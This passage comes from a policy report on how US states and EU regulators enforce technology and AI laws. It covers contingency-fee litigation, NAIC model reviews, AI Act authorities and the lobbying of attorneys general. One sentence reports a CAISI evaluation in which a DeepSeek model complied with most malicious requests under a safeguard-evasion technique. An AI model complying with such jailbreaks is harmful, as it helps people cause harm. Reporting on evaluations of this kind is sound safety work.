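A state can also hire a private law firm for a single case and pay it a contingency fee, which is a share of the money recovered. The firm usually advances the costs, including expert witness fees, so an office can get technical expertise without asking the legislature for money.

Texas used such an arrangement to sue Meta in 2022, working with two private firms, Keller Postman and McKool Smith. Since 2009 the state has forbidden companies to capture biometric identifiers, such as the geometry of a face, without telling people and getting their consent. According to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Secures $1.4 Billion Settlement with Meta*, the company ran facial recognition on virtually every face in photographs uploaded to Facebook for more than a decade. Meta called the suit meritless but agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion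 over five years.

Under its contract with Texas, each firm would receive either 11% of the recovery (about $154 million) or four times its hourly fees, whichever was less, according to Reuters' *Legal Fee Tracker*. Hourly rates were as high as $945, so the state could pay up to $3,780 for an hour's work. If Texas had lost, it would have owed the firms no fee.

Keller Postman billed Texas $93.4 million in fees for about 28,000 hours on the state's case against Meta, and McKool Smith billed $42.6 million for about half as many hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Keller Postman, McKool Smith Bill Texas $136 Million in Meta Win* (2024). ProPublica puts the state's total payment to the two firms at $143 million, about 10% of the settlement and roughly 28 times the state's annual privacy budget.

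The 42,000 hours equal about 21 years of full-time work. Colorado's consumer section spends just under $150,000 a year per employee, so the same hours from its staff would cost about $3 million. But a state that uses its own staff has to pay them whether it wins or loses, and it may not have enough experienced people to take on Meta.

The multiplier is meant to pay for that risk. A firm that collects four times its fees when it wins and nothing when it loses will average its ordinary rates if it wins one case in four, and more if it wins more often. Whether four was a fair multiple in this case depends on how likely Texas was to win in 2022, which is hard to judge after a settlement.

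### Do the fees decide which cases a state brings?

Critics say contingency fees lead states towards cases with large payouts. The Massachusetts case against the student lender Earnest ended in a payment of $2.5 million. A fee of 11% would have been $275,000, which covers fewer than 300 hours at $945 an hour and adds nothing for the risk of losing. The Texas case against Pieces, a medical AI company, produced no payment, so a firm on contingency would have earned nothing. An office that depended on contingency firms would rarely bring cases with small or no payouts, even if those cases would protect many people.

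The fees may also affect what a state asks for in a settlement. Darren McCarty, who ran civil litigation for the Texas AG until 2020, told ProPublica that private lawyers have an incentive to put money ahead of terms that protect residents. In May 2025 Texas secured $1.38 billion from Google with help from another private firm, Norton Rose Fulbright. Google's spokesperson said the settlement, which was not yet final, would not place new restrictions on the company's practices. The 40-state settlement over location tracking brought in much less money but required new disclosures, limits on sharing users' locations with advertisers and annual compliance reports.

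The Meta contract limited Keller Postman's incentive to maximize the payout. The firm's hourly formula produced less than 11% of the recovery, so above about $850 million, a larger settlement would not have raised its fee for the same hours. Below that level, a larger settlement would have meant a larger fee. The formula may also have encouraged the firm to work more hours, since that would have meant a higher bill.

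Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, argues that his office lacks the in-house resources to take on huge companies, which can overwhelm most legal teams. His spokesperson told ProPublica that contingency cases had brought in more than $2 billion and that Texas could not have gotten a better return. The resource argument is weaker for Texas than for a small state, because Paxton's office employs more than 700 attorneys. New York and California signed no contingency contracts between 2015 and mid-2025, while Texas signed 13. California used its own staff to reach a settlement with Google over location tracking, but for only $93 million.

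Under a contingency contract, the state also pays no fee if it loses. But it gives up part of the recovery when it wins, and its own lawyers gain less experience for the next case. The arrangement may still be worthwhile for a small state that needs help with one large case.

How a state chooses its firms also matters. Texas does not require competitive bids or cap fees, and several of the firms had personal or political ties to Paxton. Florida requires the AG to justify a contingency contract in writing, puts most such contracts out to bid and caps each fee at $50 million, about half of what Keller Postman received from Texas. Such rules do not prevent firms from donating to the official who hires them. Garcia (2026), in *Attorney General James Uthmeier is raising hundreds of thousands from firms*, reported from public records that Florida's attorney general has raised at least $300,000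 from law firms and other vendors with contracts from his office, including $50,000 from Keller Postman.

### AI tools inside enforcement offices

AI could do some of the work that offices now hire or borrow people to do, but there is little public evidence that state enforcers use it that way. Sorting complaints would be an obvious place to start. If CalPrivacy has ten enforcement attorneys, the quarter of their time spent on complaints equals two and a half full-time lawyers, and a tool that did half of that reading would free up more than one lawyer's time. Staff could check the tool by reading a random sample of the complaints it ranked lowest.

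California's campaign finance agency, the Fair Political Practices Commission, has requested $100,000 a year for software that detects AI-generated images, audio and video. A state law requires campaigns to label political advertisements that AI created or substantially altered. The agency had not bought the software as of March 2026. It expected to need subpoenas and interviews even with the software, and its request included more than twice that amount for an investigator, a half-time attorney and other costs. Detectors make mistakes, so a positive result would be a reason to investigate but weak evidence on its own.

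Document review is a more established use. Lawyers have used machine learning to rank documents by relevance since at least 2012, when a federal judge approved the method in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Suppose a company hands over 400,000 documents and the software sets aside 380,000 as irrelevant. If lawyers read 1,500 of those at random and find nothing relevant, they can be 95% confident that the set-aside documents include fewer than about 760 relevant ones. An office without engineers can manage this check, but it could still miss an email that would win the case.

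Newer language models could also summarize the files and suggest what to ask for next. No state AG appears to have published results from using them on a company's documents. Companies' lawyers, such as those at Troutman Pepper Locke, have been more open about their own tools.

Offices could also use AI to test products, for example by having a model pose as hundreds of teenagers and talk to a chatbot. In the best-known state test so far, a human investigator in Pennsylvania told a chatbot that he felt sad and empty. An automated test could cover far more conversations, but the company could object that no real teenager writes like the model did. The office would then need a witness to explain how it designed the test and why the simulated messages were realistic.

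## Central technical assistance in the United States and Europe

An insurance commissioner whose staff cannot judge an insurer's pricing model can ask a shared team of specialists to examine it for free, but an attorney general investigating a hiring tool has no permanent team like this to call. European regulators have several sources of shared help, and European law sends some of the hardest cases to a central body.

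### Pricing models and the insurance commissioners

The team belongs to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a nonprofit whose members are the chief insurance regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. Its 2026 budget, adopted in December 2025, provides for 576 positions and $186.3 million in spending (NAIC, 2025). Members' dues bring in $2.6 million, about 1.5% of operating revenue. Most of the rest comes from fees that insurers, agents and others pay for filings, licenses and data. The NAIC can therefore employ specialists even if many states would rather let others pay for them. The Consortium of Privacy Regulators, by contrast, has announced no common budget.

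Insurers often price car and home policies with a generalized linear model (GLM), which usually multiplies a base price by a factor for each characteristic. If the base price is $1,000, the factor for young drivers is 1.20 and the factor for low mileage is 0.90, a young driver who drives little pays $1,000 × 1.20 × 0.90 = $1,080. Insurers estimate the factors from past claims. An insurance department without staff who can read such a model may be unable to tell whether the 1.20 reflects a reliable pattern in those claims or a few chance losses.

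The NAIC began planning its review service in 2018 and set up the basic parts in 2019. It described the procedure in a draft manual (NAIC, 2025), which a task force of state regulators adopted in autumn 2025 (NAIC, *Meeting Summary Report*, 2025). Under the draft, a state first signs an agreement, which is free and does not oblige it to request reviews. When an insurer files a model, the state's reviewer checks a shared database for an earlier review. If there is none, the reviewer collects the documents on a checklist from the insurer and requests a review. NAIC staff reply within two business days with a date.

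The staff then write a technical report. The state decides which objections to send the insurer, and the staff assess the insurer's answers, aiming to finish within 30 days. If important questions remain, the state arranges a call with the insurer. The report goes into the database, where regulators from every state that signed the agreement can read it.

One common way to check a model is to sort policies by predicted cost, divide them into perhaps 20 equal groups, and compare the average predicted claims with the average actual claims in each group. If the model predicted $1,500 for the most expensive group and actual claims averaged $1,480, the prediction was close. If they averaged $900, the insurer is probably overcharging those customers.

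The state decides whether to accept or reject a model. The NAIC does not write the state's objections or recommend a decision. It also does not test whether a model's results correlate with race or another protected characteristic, or whether the model has a disparate impact.

That last limit matters a great deal for group-level harm. Insurance law generally forbids "unfairly discriminatory" rates, which mainly means charging different prices to people with the same expected costs. A review can help determine whether an insurer does this. But a factor can predict claims accurately and still raise premiums mostly for one racial group, and a state will need its own analyst to find out whether it does.

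The usual way to estimate policyholders' race is to infer it from their names. In August 2024 a speaker from the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body, told the task force that state insurance regulators tend to dislike such methods, according to minutes in the NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force* (2024). Nobody can calculate an impact ratio if insurers do not record race and regulators will not estimate it. The society's research had found less racial effect than expected from credit scores, but more reason for concern about location and especially homeownership.

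The reports are also awkward to use in litigation. The NAIC supplies them "as is" and keeps its methods and working papers. A state that wants the NAIC's help at a hearing must give notice and pay the expenses. Only insurance regulators can use the database, so an attorney general investigating the same insurer would not normally see the report.

### A nine-month queue

The NAIC originally aimed for a queue of about 30 days. By August 2024 the queue had grown to nine months, and the team stopped accepting new models. The NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2024) describes a moratorium of six to nine months to let the team finish reviews it had already booked.

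A queue can grow this long without a surge in demand if requests exceed capacity by only a fifth, month after month. Suppose a team finishes 10 reports a month and states request 12. After 40 months the backlog has grown by 80 reports, or eight months' work, so a one-month queue has become a nine-month queue.

Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, told the task force that he was already holding back requests to the NAIC team because of its workload. He said that states had too many filings and too few staff, and suggested a massive expansion of the team, which might be easier than hiring in each state. Low use of the team is therefore hard to interpret, because a state that asks for nothing may need no help, not know what to ask, or be trying to spare an overworked team.

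The draft manual limits reviews mainly to the 20 largest insurance groups and to outside vendors that operate in at least ten states, with exceptions for novel models. A state can submit at most two new models a month, and states with fewer recent requests go first. The team reserves at least four places a month for states that must answer a filing quickly, often within 30 days.

Choosing the largest insurers makes sense because a report on their models can help many states. But the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), a trade group, objected that size is a poor guide to risk, since large companies can afford skilled modelers. In a letter included in the NAIC's *2026 Proposed Charges* (2025), the APCIA suggested ranking insurers by complaint rate or the quality of their internal controls. Complaints would miss errors that customers cannot see, but the criticism of size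 seems fair because a small insurer's badly built model may get no review from anyone who understands it.

According to the NAIC's *2025 annual report*, the team has since cut its turnaround time by writing one fuller report and dropping a step from the process, but the annual report gives no number of days. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), another trade group, wrote in July 2025 that NAIC reviews still tended to be slower than the states' own. NAMIC cited its members' experience but no figures, and insurers have an interest in quick approvals.

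Money does not seem to be the main obstacle. The NAIC ended 2024 with net assets of $210 million, against a current reserve target of $174.9 million. Its 2026 budget adds 17 positions at an average cost of about $173,000 each in 2027. Five more model reviewers at twice that cost would add about $1.7 million a year, less than 1% of the budget. But the new positions cover investments, life insurance, disaster risk, software and administration, and none of their descriptions mentions reviewing pricing models. Each state has little influence over the priorities of a body with 56 members.

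The public cannot tell how much states use the service. The NAIC does not appear to publish the number of reviews, and it does not release the list of states that have signed, although a state may disclose its own participation. Allstate, a large insurer, asked for the list so that it could point regulators in a new state to an existing report. Some confidentiality is reasonable because reviews contain trade secrets, but the NAIC could, without revealing anything about a particular company, publish how many reviews it completes, how long they take and how often insurers then change their models.

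### Training and standard questions

The NAIC also gives states knowledge they can use without waiting for a report. It finished a series of training videos on GLMs in 2025, and its staff found that examiners who check insurers' finances or treatment of customers could use them too. Regulators meet privately about once a month to discuss filings.

Regulators can learn from colleagues elsewhere, as a public discussion in August 2025 illustrates. According to minutes in the NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force* (2025), Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania asked what insurers do when they lack information about a customer. Suppose a model multiplies the premium by 0.97 for people who qualify for a discount and by 1.00 for everyone else. An insurer that uses 1.00 when the information is missing treats the customer as ineligible. Roosevelt Mosley, a consultant who spoke at APCIA's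 request, preferred the average of the two factors, which is 0.985 if the groups are the same size. On a $2,000 premium, the average would save the customer $30 compared with a factor of 1.00.

Pennsylvania's draft regulation would require insurers to ask customers for the missing information unless 2.5% or less of the data for a variable is missing. A Florida regulator said that asking every customer about every item would be unworkable. An examiner who knows about the problem can ask any insurer what its model does with a blank field, even if the examiner can't build a model.

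The NAIC's AI evaluation tool applies this approach more widely. A state examiner sends an insurer four sets of questions about how it uses AI, how it manages the risks, and whether any of the uses are high-risk. The insurer returns its answers to the state, which decides what to do. NOLHGA (2026), an association of state insurance guaranty funds, reported in January that 10 to 12 states had agreed to try the tool. By spring, 11 or 12 were using it in examinations and general inquiries, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams (2026).

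During the drafting, Iowa wanted to let insurers give a range instead of an exact number, and to accept answers in another format if they covered substantially the same ground. Virginia opposed both. Exact answers in one format would be easier for a generalist examiner to compare across companies, while Iowa's approach would cost insurers less. In either case, the examiner receives only what the company knows and chooses to report, so an insurer that never tested its model for bias could complete the form truthfully without revealing any bias in the model.

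Some insurers buy their models from outside companies. An NAIC working group has proposed a framework that would require those vendors to register with state insurance departments, document how they manage their models, and supply information on request. In August 2026 the group published a framework for comment that covers vendors used in property and casualty pricing and underwriting, according to Willkie's *NAIC Report* (2026). Such a register would give insurance regulators a list of companies to ask, which New York City's consumer department lacks for hiring tools.

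The NAIC may also use AI to reduce its own workload. NAMIC reported in August 2026 that regulators had heard about NAIC work on using AI to review pricing GLMs. A separate tool, which the NAIC gave to a few pilot states in August 2025, finds contract language and helps staff judge whether it meets state rules. If software could draft model reviews, specialists could concentrate on the difficult parts. But the NAIC would have to measure how often the software misses a serious flaw, because every state that relied on the review would miss it too.

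### When states ignore the advice

The NAIC has also tested shared advice in long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and help at home. Many insurers priced these policies too low decades ago and later asked for large premium increases. In April 2022, NAIC members adopted a voluntary program in which a team of experienced actuaries analyzes an insurer's request and sends its recommendations to each participating state.

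Insurers hoped that the states would then give similar answers. But their trade group, the American Council of Life Insurers, complained that staff in many of the states testing the program continued to act independently (ThinkAdvisor, 2022). Sidley's *Insurance Update* (2024) describes amendments that limit the program to a single method, based on Minnesota's. This may reduce disagreement between the actuaries who advise the states, but commissioners still do not have to follow the actuaries' recommendations.

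The complaint comes from the companies that wanted the increases, and a state may have good reasons to refuse them. Actuaries can calculate the increase an insurer needs to cover its costs, but not how much of the insurer's old mistake an 80-year-old policyholder should pay for. Local officials should make that choice, but an office should be able to explain whether it rejected the calculation or the value judgment behind it.

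### Federal technical offices

The FTC created its Office of Technology in February 2023 to support the agency's own investigations, advise its staff and commissioners, and follow new technology. A state is most likely to benefit from the office when it works on a case jointly with the FTC, which requires the FTC to want the case too. The agency also runs Consumer Sentinel, a complaint database that state and local enforcers can search for free. The database can help them spot fraud that crosses state lines, but it contains few leads on harms that victims never notice.

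The FTC has less capacity to share than it did. In May 2025 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress that he was reducing the staff from about 1,300 at the start of the fiscal year to about 1,100. These figures cover the whole agency, so they do not show how many technologists it lost.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. It was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it and told it to make voluntary testing agreements with developers, evaluate national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The department did not list testing products for state attorneys general among the center's tasks.

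States can still copy CAISI's published methods. In September 2025, CAISI reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. An attorney general could hire a contractor to run a similar comparison of companion chatbots, using conversations about self-harm instead of malicious requests.

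Federal help also creates a conflict of interest, because the administration is trying to override some state AI laws, including some rules against disparate impact. A state that used federal technologists to prove a biased outcome would be relying on officials who oppose the kind of law it was enforcing.

### Data protection in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in 2018. National authorities enforce it, and each government must give its authority the people, money and technical resources it needs, but the law sets no minimum number of technologists. In 2020 Brave, which makes a privacy-focused browser, found that only five of 28 national authorities had more than ten technology specialists. The figure is old and Brave campaigns for stricter enforcement, but it shows that a general duty to provide resources can still leave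 authorities with few technologists.

When a company operates in several countries, the authority where it has its main European establishment leads the case. Ireland therefore leads many cases against the largest American technology companies. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the lead authority must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities vote on a binding decision. Technical difficulty alone does not require referral.

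The WhatsApp case shows how long each stage can take. Ireland opened its investigation in December 2018 and sent its draft to the other authorities in December 2020, proposing a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight authorities objected. After months of talks, Ireland referred the dispute to the board in June 2021. In late July, the board reached its decision and told Ireland to reassess the fine. Ireland announced a fine of €225 million in September.

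The whole process took about 33 months, and the board needed less than two of them. Referral led to a much larger fine, but it could not speed up the earlier investigation. A 2025 European regulation sets deadlines to make such investigations faster. From April 2027, authorities will generally have 15 months to finish a cross-border investigation, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. A deadline may push a slow office to act, but an office with too few specialists could meet it by investigating less thoroughly.

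Through its Support Pool of Experts, the board also pays outside specialists to work on projects for national authorities. One project produced a free tool for auditing websites, which the board released in January 2024 for lawyers as well as technical staff. Several authorities can use it on the same day, whereas each NAIC review occupies a specialist. Such tools suit repeated checks, like finding which trackers a website loads. They are less useful for a company's own scoring model, because each model has different inputs and the authority first has to obtain them.

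### Authorities under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act similarly divides enforcement between national market surveillance authorities, which check AI products and systems, and the AI Office, a body within the European Commission (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The national authorities will police most high-risk uses, including hiring software and credit scoring. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

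Governments must give the national authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources. This duty is more specific than the GDPR's because it requires each authority to have enough permanent staff who together understand AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. Governments must also report to the Commission on these resources every two years. They had to name their authorities by August 2, 2025, and many missed the date. A government can name an existing agency by law or decree, but to staff it for the new work, it needs a budget and people who could often earn more at the companies they would inspect.

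The main test of the act's support system will come when the obligations for high-risk systems take effect. In June 2026, EU governments approved a change that delayed them to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. Countries that are behind have gained time to recruit staff, but their authorities will have no cases under the hiring and credit rules to learn from until the end of 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the support system works for group-level harm.

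National authorities decide whether to use most of this support. They can call on members of a scientific panel of independent experts, though they may have to pay. The act also provides for testing support structures, which are laboratories or other bodies that the Commission designates to test systems and give technical advice. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what the office considers relevant within 30 days.

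An American state investigating a small company's chatbot may find that the company knows little about the model it rents from a larger developer. The state can demand the developer's files, but only by writing another civil investigative demand and perhaps defending it in a distant court. Under the AI Act, a national authority with the same problem can send one reasoned request to an office that already supervises the developer.

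When one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system based on it, the act lets the AI Office supervise both, instead of leaving the system to a national authority. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, complicate this division of work and could delay intervention. If a German firm's recruiting agent, built on an American company's model, rejects too many women, the fault may lie in the model, the firm's instructions, or the records the agent consulted. The German authority would supervise the agent and the AI Office the model, and each could wait for the other to find the cause.

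Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that governments can pay for the deep technical expertise needed to oversee agents. If so, central bodies would compete with national authorities for the same few specialists, and a large AI Office could leave those authorities with even fewer.

### Help, referral or transfer

These arrangements differ most in who sets them in motion and who has the final word:

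| Arrangement | How it starts | What comes back | Who decides | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC model review | A state asks | A confidential report | The state | No public totals; nine-month queue in August 2024 |
| NAIC AI evaluation tool | An examiner sends the questions | The insurer's answers | The state | 11 or 12 pilot states in spring 2026 |
| Long-term care review | An insurer submits a request | A recommended increase | Each state | Insurers complained that many states' staff went their own way |
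| European Data Protection Board | The lead authority must refer an unresolved dispute | A binding decision | The board, on the disputed points | Raised the WhatsApp fine to €225 million |
| AI Act experts and testing bodies | A national authority asks | Tests or advice | The national authority | High-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| AI Office, general-purpose models | The office acts itself | Central supervision | The AI Office | No direct test of help to local offices |

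Help on request is easiest for states to accept because it takes no power away from them, but it depends on an office knowing that it needs help. New York City's consumer department could have consulted the city's technologists on its hiring cases and did not. The NAIC's free research library answered 180 requests from 40 of its 56 jurisdictions in 2025, and the other 16 made none. Some of those 16 may have had no questions, but asking for a technical review takes more knowledge than asking for an article.

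Insurance departments have an advantage over AGs because many states require insurers to file their rates, so regulators receive the model, often with a deadline for reviewing it. Even regulators who do not understand the model know there is something to review. An AG usually has nothing to review until someone reports a harm or the office looks for one. If the NAIC's team worked for the AGs instead, it could strengthen their existing cases but would find few new ones unless it also had the staff and legal authority to test products without a request.

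A legislature could reach offices that never ask for help by requiring enforcers to get a technical opinion before they close a case about an automated decision. If every case went to the center, its queue would soon resemble the NAIC's in 2024. A narrower rule could require referral only when a case meets a test that a lawyer can check, such as an impact ratio below 0.8 in the company's own records. The local office would still decide whether to sue, but it would have to give reasons for dropping a case that the specialists thought was strong.

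Moving cases to a central office makes most sense when every jurisdiction faces the same product. Dozens of states do not each need to learn how one developer tests its general-purpose model. But if the central office declines a case or settles it for little, there may be nobody else able to act. In the RealPage case, ten states were able to continue after the Justice Department settled for no money because they had kept their own claims when they joined the federal suit.

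States that rely on one central body also share its mistakes. Suppose ten states review the same model separately, and each has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten instead relied on a better central team that misses the flaw only 5% of the time, they would all be unaware of it in one case out of 20. In practice, reviewers with the same training often make the same mistakes, and ten separate reviews cost far more than one. But the risk of shared mistakes is still a reason to let a state order a second opinion, and to tell it which earlier report it is relying on.

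The shared body can also stop helping. The NAIC closed its service to new models because of a backlog, and a federal office could do the same if a new administration had different priorities. NAMIC has urged insurance departments to rebuild their own staffs, arguing that this keeps oversight in line with each state's needs and legal responsibilities. Its members would like faster approvals, but the advice holds for regulators too. A local office needs at least one person who can tell when a model requires a specialist, write the request and question the answer. That capacity already appears thin. According to the NAIC's manual, states often sign the review agreement as a precaution in case their own modeling expert resigns.

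## Capture and political influence

An office without its own specialist still has to learn how an AI system works, and the people who know most about it usually work for the company that sells it. Relying on them risks capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the interests of those it regulates. In a classic 1971 account, the economist George Stigler argued that a regulated industry tries harder than the public to influence the regulator because the industry has a lot at stake in each decision, while each member of the public has little. Capture can happen without bribery, because an official who hears mostly from one side may gradually come to see problems the way that side does.

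### One regulator or fifty

If a single agency regulates an industry, the industry has to win over only that agency to prevent enforcement. Under decentralized enforcement, it has to influence dozens of offices whose leaders belong to different parties and answer to different voters. If each of the 50 state attorneys general had a 90% chance of ignoring some harm and decided independently of the others, the chance that all 50 would ignore it would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, compared with 90% for a single national agency that was equally likely to ignore it. On average, five attorneys general would act.

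This protection weakens quickly if someone influences every office a little. If lobbying cut each office's chance of acting from 10% to 5%, few people would notice a change in any one state, but the chance that none of the 50 acted would rise to about 8%.

The calculation also assumes that offices act independently, but real offices read the same news stories, send staff to the same conferences and mostly wait for complaints. Suppose half of all harms almost never come to light through complaints, so that each office has a 99.9% chance of ignoring one of those and an 80.1% chance of ignoring one of the rest. Each office's average chance of ignoring a harm is still 90%, but the chance that every office ignores a harm picked at random is now about 48%, almost all of it from the hidden half.

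How often states act together depends on the subject. Bernstein and Frascella found that more than 90% of states' participation in data breach cases came through multistate coalitions, while single states brought more than 90% of data privacy cases. A company can concentrate on the few offices that lead a coalition, but it has to deal with each state that acts separately, and each of those states has to do its own technical work.

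Many harms also have very few possible enforcers. If landlords in one city use a locally made program to screen tenants, probably only the state's AG and perhaps a city office have reason to act. If each office independently has a 90% chance of ignoring the harm, the chance that both ignore it is 0.9², or 81%. Without a city office, the chance is 90%, the same as for the national agency.

### Lobbying one office at a time

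The most detailed evidence of how companies influence AGs is a New York Times series by Lipton (2014), who obtained more than 6,000 emails from offices in over two dozen states. In early 2013, 33 states were investigating the advertising of 5-Hour Energy, a caffeinated drink. At a Democratic fundraising weekend in California, the company's lawyer told Missouri's AG, Chris Koster, that his state was taking part. Koster had not known, and by the end of the weekend he had ordered his staff to withdraw. He later said he thought the investigation had no merit.

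Three other states sued the company in 2014 even without Missouri. Koster's next decision may have had a wider effect. He began requiring his consumer lawyers to get approval from his top aides before investigating any publicly traded company or any company with more than ten employees, an idea he credited to an executive of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The rule would have covered nearly every firm that sells or uses hiring software. An investigation of a group-level harm often has to start from a staff member's suspicion, and under this rule staff needed approval from the officials whom lobbyists knew best before they could investigate.

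When Pam Bondi was Florida's attorney general, lawyers from one lobbying firm urged her office not to pursue an online college and the nutrition company Herbalife. The office opened no case against either and said it had received few complaints. That may have been the real reason. But a lack of complaints is a poor reason not to act when victims cannot see the harm, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether an office is using it as an excuse.

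Bondi's office also dropped her predecessor's suit against online travel companies over hotel taxes, as the firm had lobbied it to do. The office said the tax law was ambiguous. A state legislator had estimated the loss at $100 million a year. Hawaii's AG told HuffPost that his office had pursued travel companies for back taxes even though they attended the same conferences as he did. Hawaii's efforts could not recover Florida's money, but several Florida counties kept litigating, a kind of backup that local harms need and often lack.

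Companies also gave AGs information, sometimes as documents ready to sign. In 2011 Oklahoma's AG, Scott Pruitt, sent federal regulators a three-page letter arguing that they had overestimated pollution from new gas wells. Lawyers for Devon Energy, a gas producer, had written it, and his staff had changed only a few words. Pruitt said he dealt with the industry to gather information from experts. An office that cannot check a chatbot's error rate is in much the same position as one unable to verify an emissions estimate.

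Officials' later jobs are another route to capture. As Washington State's AG, Rob McKenna sued to block T-Mobile's merger with AT&T, and after leaving office he lobbied his successor on T-Mobile's behalf. The AG practice at Troutman Pepper Locke has more than 50 lawyers, including three former deputy AGs and seven former assistant AGs. The prospect of such a job could make an official lenient, but it could also make one tougher, because law firms want people who have run serious investigations. The risk of capture may be greater for technologists, since an office often has only one and AI companies can pay far more.

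In Lipton's examples, lobbying came before favorable decisions, but the examples don't establish what the AGs would have decided without it. He was also looking for suspicious cases. AGs sometimes put pressure on companies as well. Executives of the company behind 5-Hour Energy gave more than $280,000 to AGs' political funds after the investigation began, and the company compared the requests for money to demands for "ransom".

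The series led to some reforms. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) stopped taking corporate money for its annual summit, which Google and Facebook had helped sponsor, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Effort grows to curb lobbyists' influence on AGs*. Koster's campaign stopped accepting contributions from anyone with a case that was before his office or had been resolved in the previous 90 days (The Missouri Times' *Koster adopts campaign transparency standards*). But his policy bound only his own campaign, and NAAG had depended less on corporate money than the other associations did. In 2019, one of those associations, the Conference of Western Attorneys General, set up a national group called the Attorney General Alliance (AGA), which relies heavily on sponsors.

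### What a sponsor of the Attorney General Alliance gets

The AGA brings together AGs of both parties at conferences, working groups and foreign trips. It took in about $10 million in the year to June 2023 and spent more than $6 million on travel and events, according to ABC News' *About half of US state AGs went on France trip* (2024). Sponsors contributed nearly $27 million between 2019 and 2023. Alaska pays about $10,000 a year in dues, and its AG acknowledged that dues cover only a very small part of the AGA's budget (KTOO's *Alaska's attorney general flew to South Africa and France* (2025)).

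The Attorney General Alliance's 2023 brochure offered corporate sponsors three places at the year's events for $20,000, or 30 places and seats on four subcommittees for $150,000. The top tier had cost $50,000 in 2020, according to Axios' *State AGs' corporate cash cow* (2022). Larger sponsors could suggest speakers, working groups and white papers. Companies could not buy tickets to single events because the alliance wanted continuing relationships with its sponsors.

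The 2023 list includes more than 200 sponsors, among them Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI. Several law firms that defend companies against attorneys general also paid, including Troutman Pepper.

Sponsorship does not protect companies from enforcement. Dozens of states sued Meta in 2023, and General Motors, Roblox and Tractor Supply, also on the list of sponsors, have since paid to settle state privacy or child safety cases. But these are the cases that became public. If a conversation over dinner led an office to close a file or accept less money, there would usually be no record. Colin Provost, who studies attorneys general at University College London, told the Associated Press that a corrupting influence is hard to prove.

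Chris Toth, who ran NAAG until 2022, wrote that the AGA seemed to exist only to give lobbyists and companies access to AGs. NAAG competes with the AGA, and its president said the remarks were Toth's own. CBS News Colorado's *Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser attends lavish event in Hawaii* reports that the AGA says academics and nonprofits attend its events free, but would not name any that had. Weiser was suing some of the companies that paid for the Hawaii event. He accepted the hospitality and kept suing, which complicates the argument for both sides.

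### The AI task force

On November 13, 2025, Attorneys General Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican, announced a national AI task force in partnership with OpenAI and Microsoft. The Attorney General Alliance runs it. According to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task* (2025), the task force will identify new AI problems, develop basic safeguards for developers, especially to protect children, and provide a permanent forum for states to coordinate their responses. Duffy reports for CNN in *OpenAI and Microsoft team up with state law enforcers* that the safeguards will be voluntary.

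The task force first met on January 14, 2026. Participating states discussed child safety, deepfake pornography, privacy and security, along with the benefits of AI for work and business (Orrick (2026)). They planned further meetings. In May, the Attorney General Alliance's *AI Task Force* page listed the two co-chairs and the same three aims, but no other members, meetings or results. The group does not appear to have published any safeguards.

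Its supporters can argue that AGs need to understand the systems they police and cannot easily get that knowledge elsewhere. For example, a lawyer who learns from a developer's engineers that their software scores every conversation for signs of self-harm would know to demand the scores in the next investigation. One briefing can also reach dozens of offices, many of which have no technologist. Jackson told CNN that bringing the states together could make it easier for them to take joint legal action. Even voluntary safeguards can have legal force, because a company that publicly promises to follow them and then breaks that promise may be deceiving consumers.

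Critics can reply that the regulated companies are teaching the regulator. Developers choose what to explain, and they have little reason to volunteer their most worrying test results. They may propose safeguards they already have, which would cost them nothing but burden smaller rivals. If a state later sued, a company could cite its compliance with the task force's standard as evidence that it had acted reasonably.

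Nearly all the topics of the first meeting concern harms that a victim or a parent can see, and biased hiring or lending tools are missing from Orrick's account. The companies may not be responsible for the omission, since Jackson and Brown had already been working on deepfakes and on chatbots' conversations with children, and voters worry about both. But a forum that includes developers and leaves out civil rights groups is unlikely to correct it.

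Washington State organized its AI task force differently. The legislature created it in 2024 with 19 members, including representatives of labor, civil rights groups and consumers as well as technology companies. Its subcommittees met more than 75 times, often in public, and the full group voted on its recommendations in public, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office (2026). It produced three reports containing 11 recommendations to lawmakers. The reports offered no training in how to investigate a company, but outsiders could see who had argued for what.

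So far the AGA's task force has not protected OpenAI. A coalition led by New York's AG subpoenaed the company in June 2026, and nine states have sued it. Neither North Carolina nor Utah is among the nine, but that is weak evidence of leniency, since two states picked at random would both be missing about two-thirds of the time. If the task force publishes safeguards, a better test of leniency will be whether they require anything OpenAI and Microsoft were not already doing.

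### Campaign money

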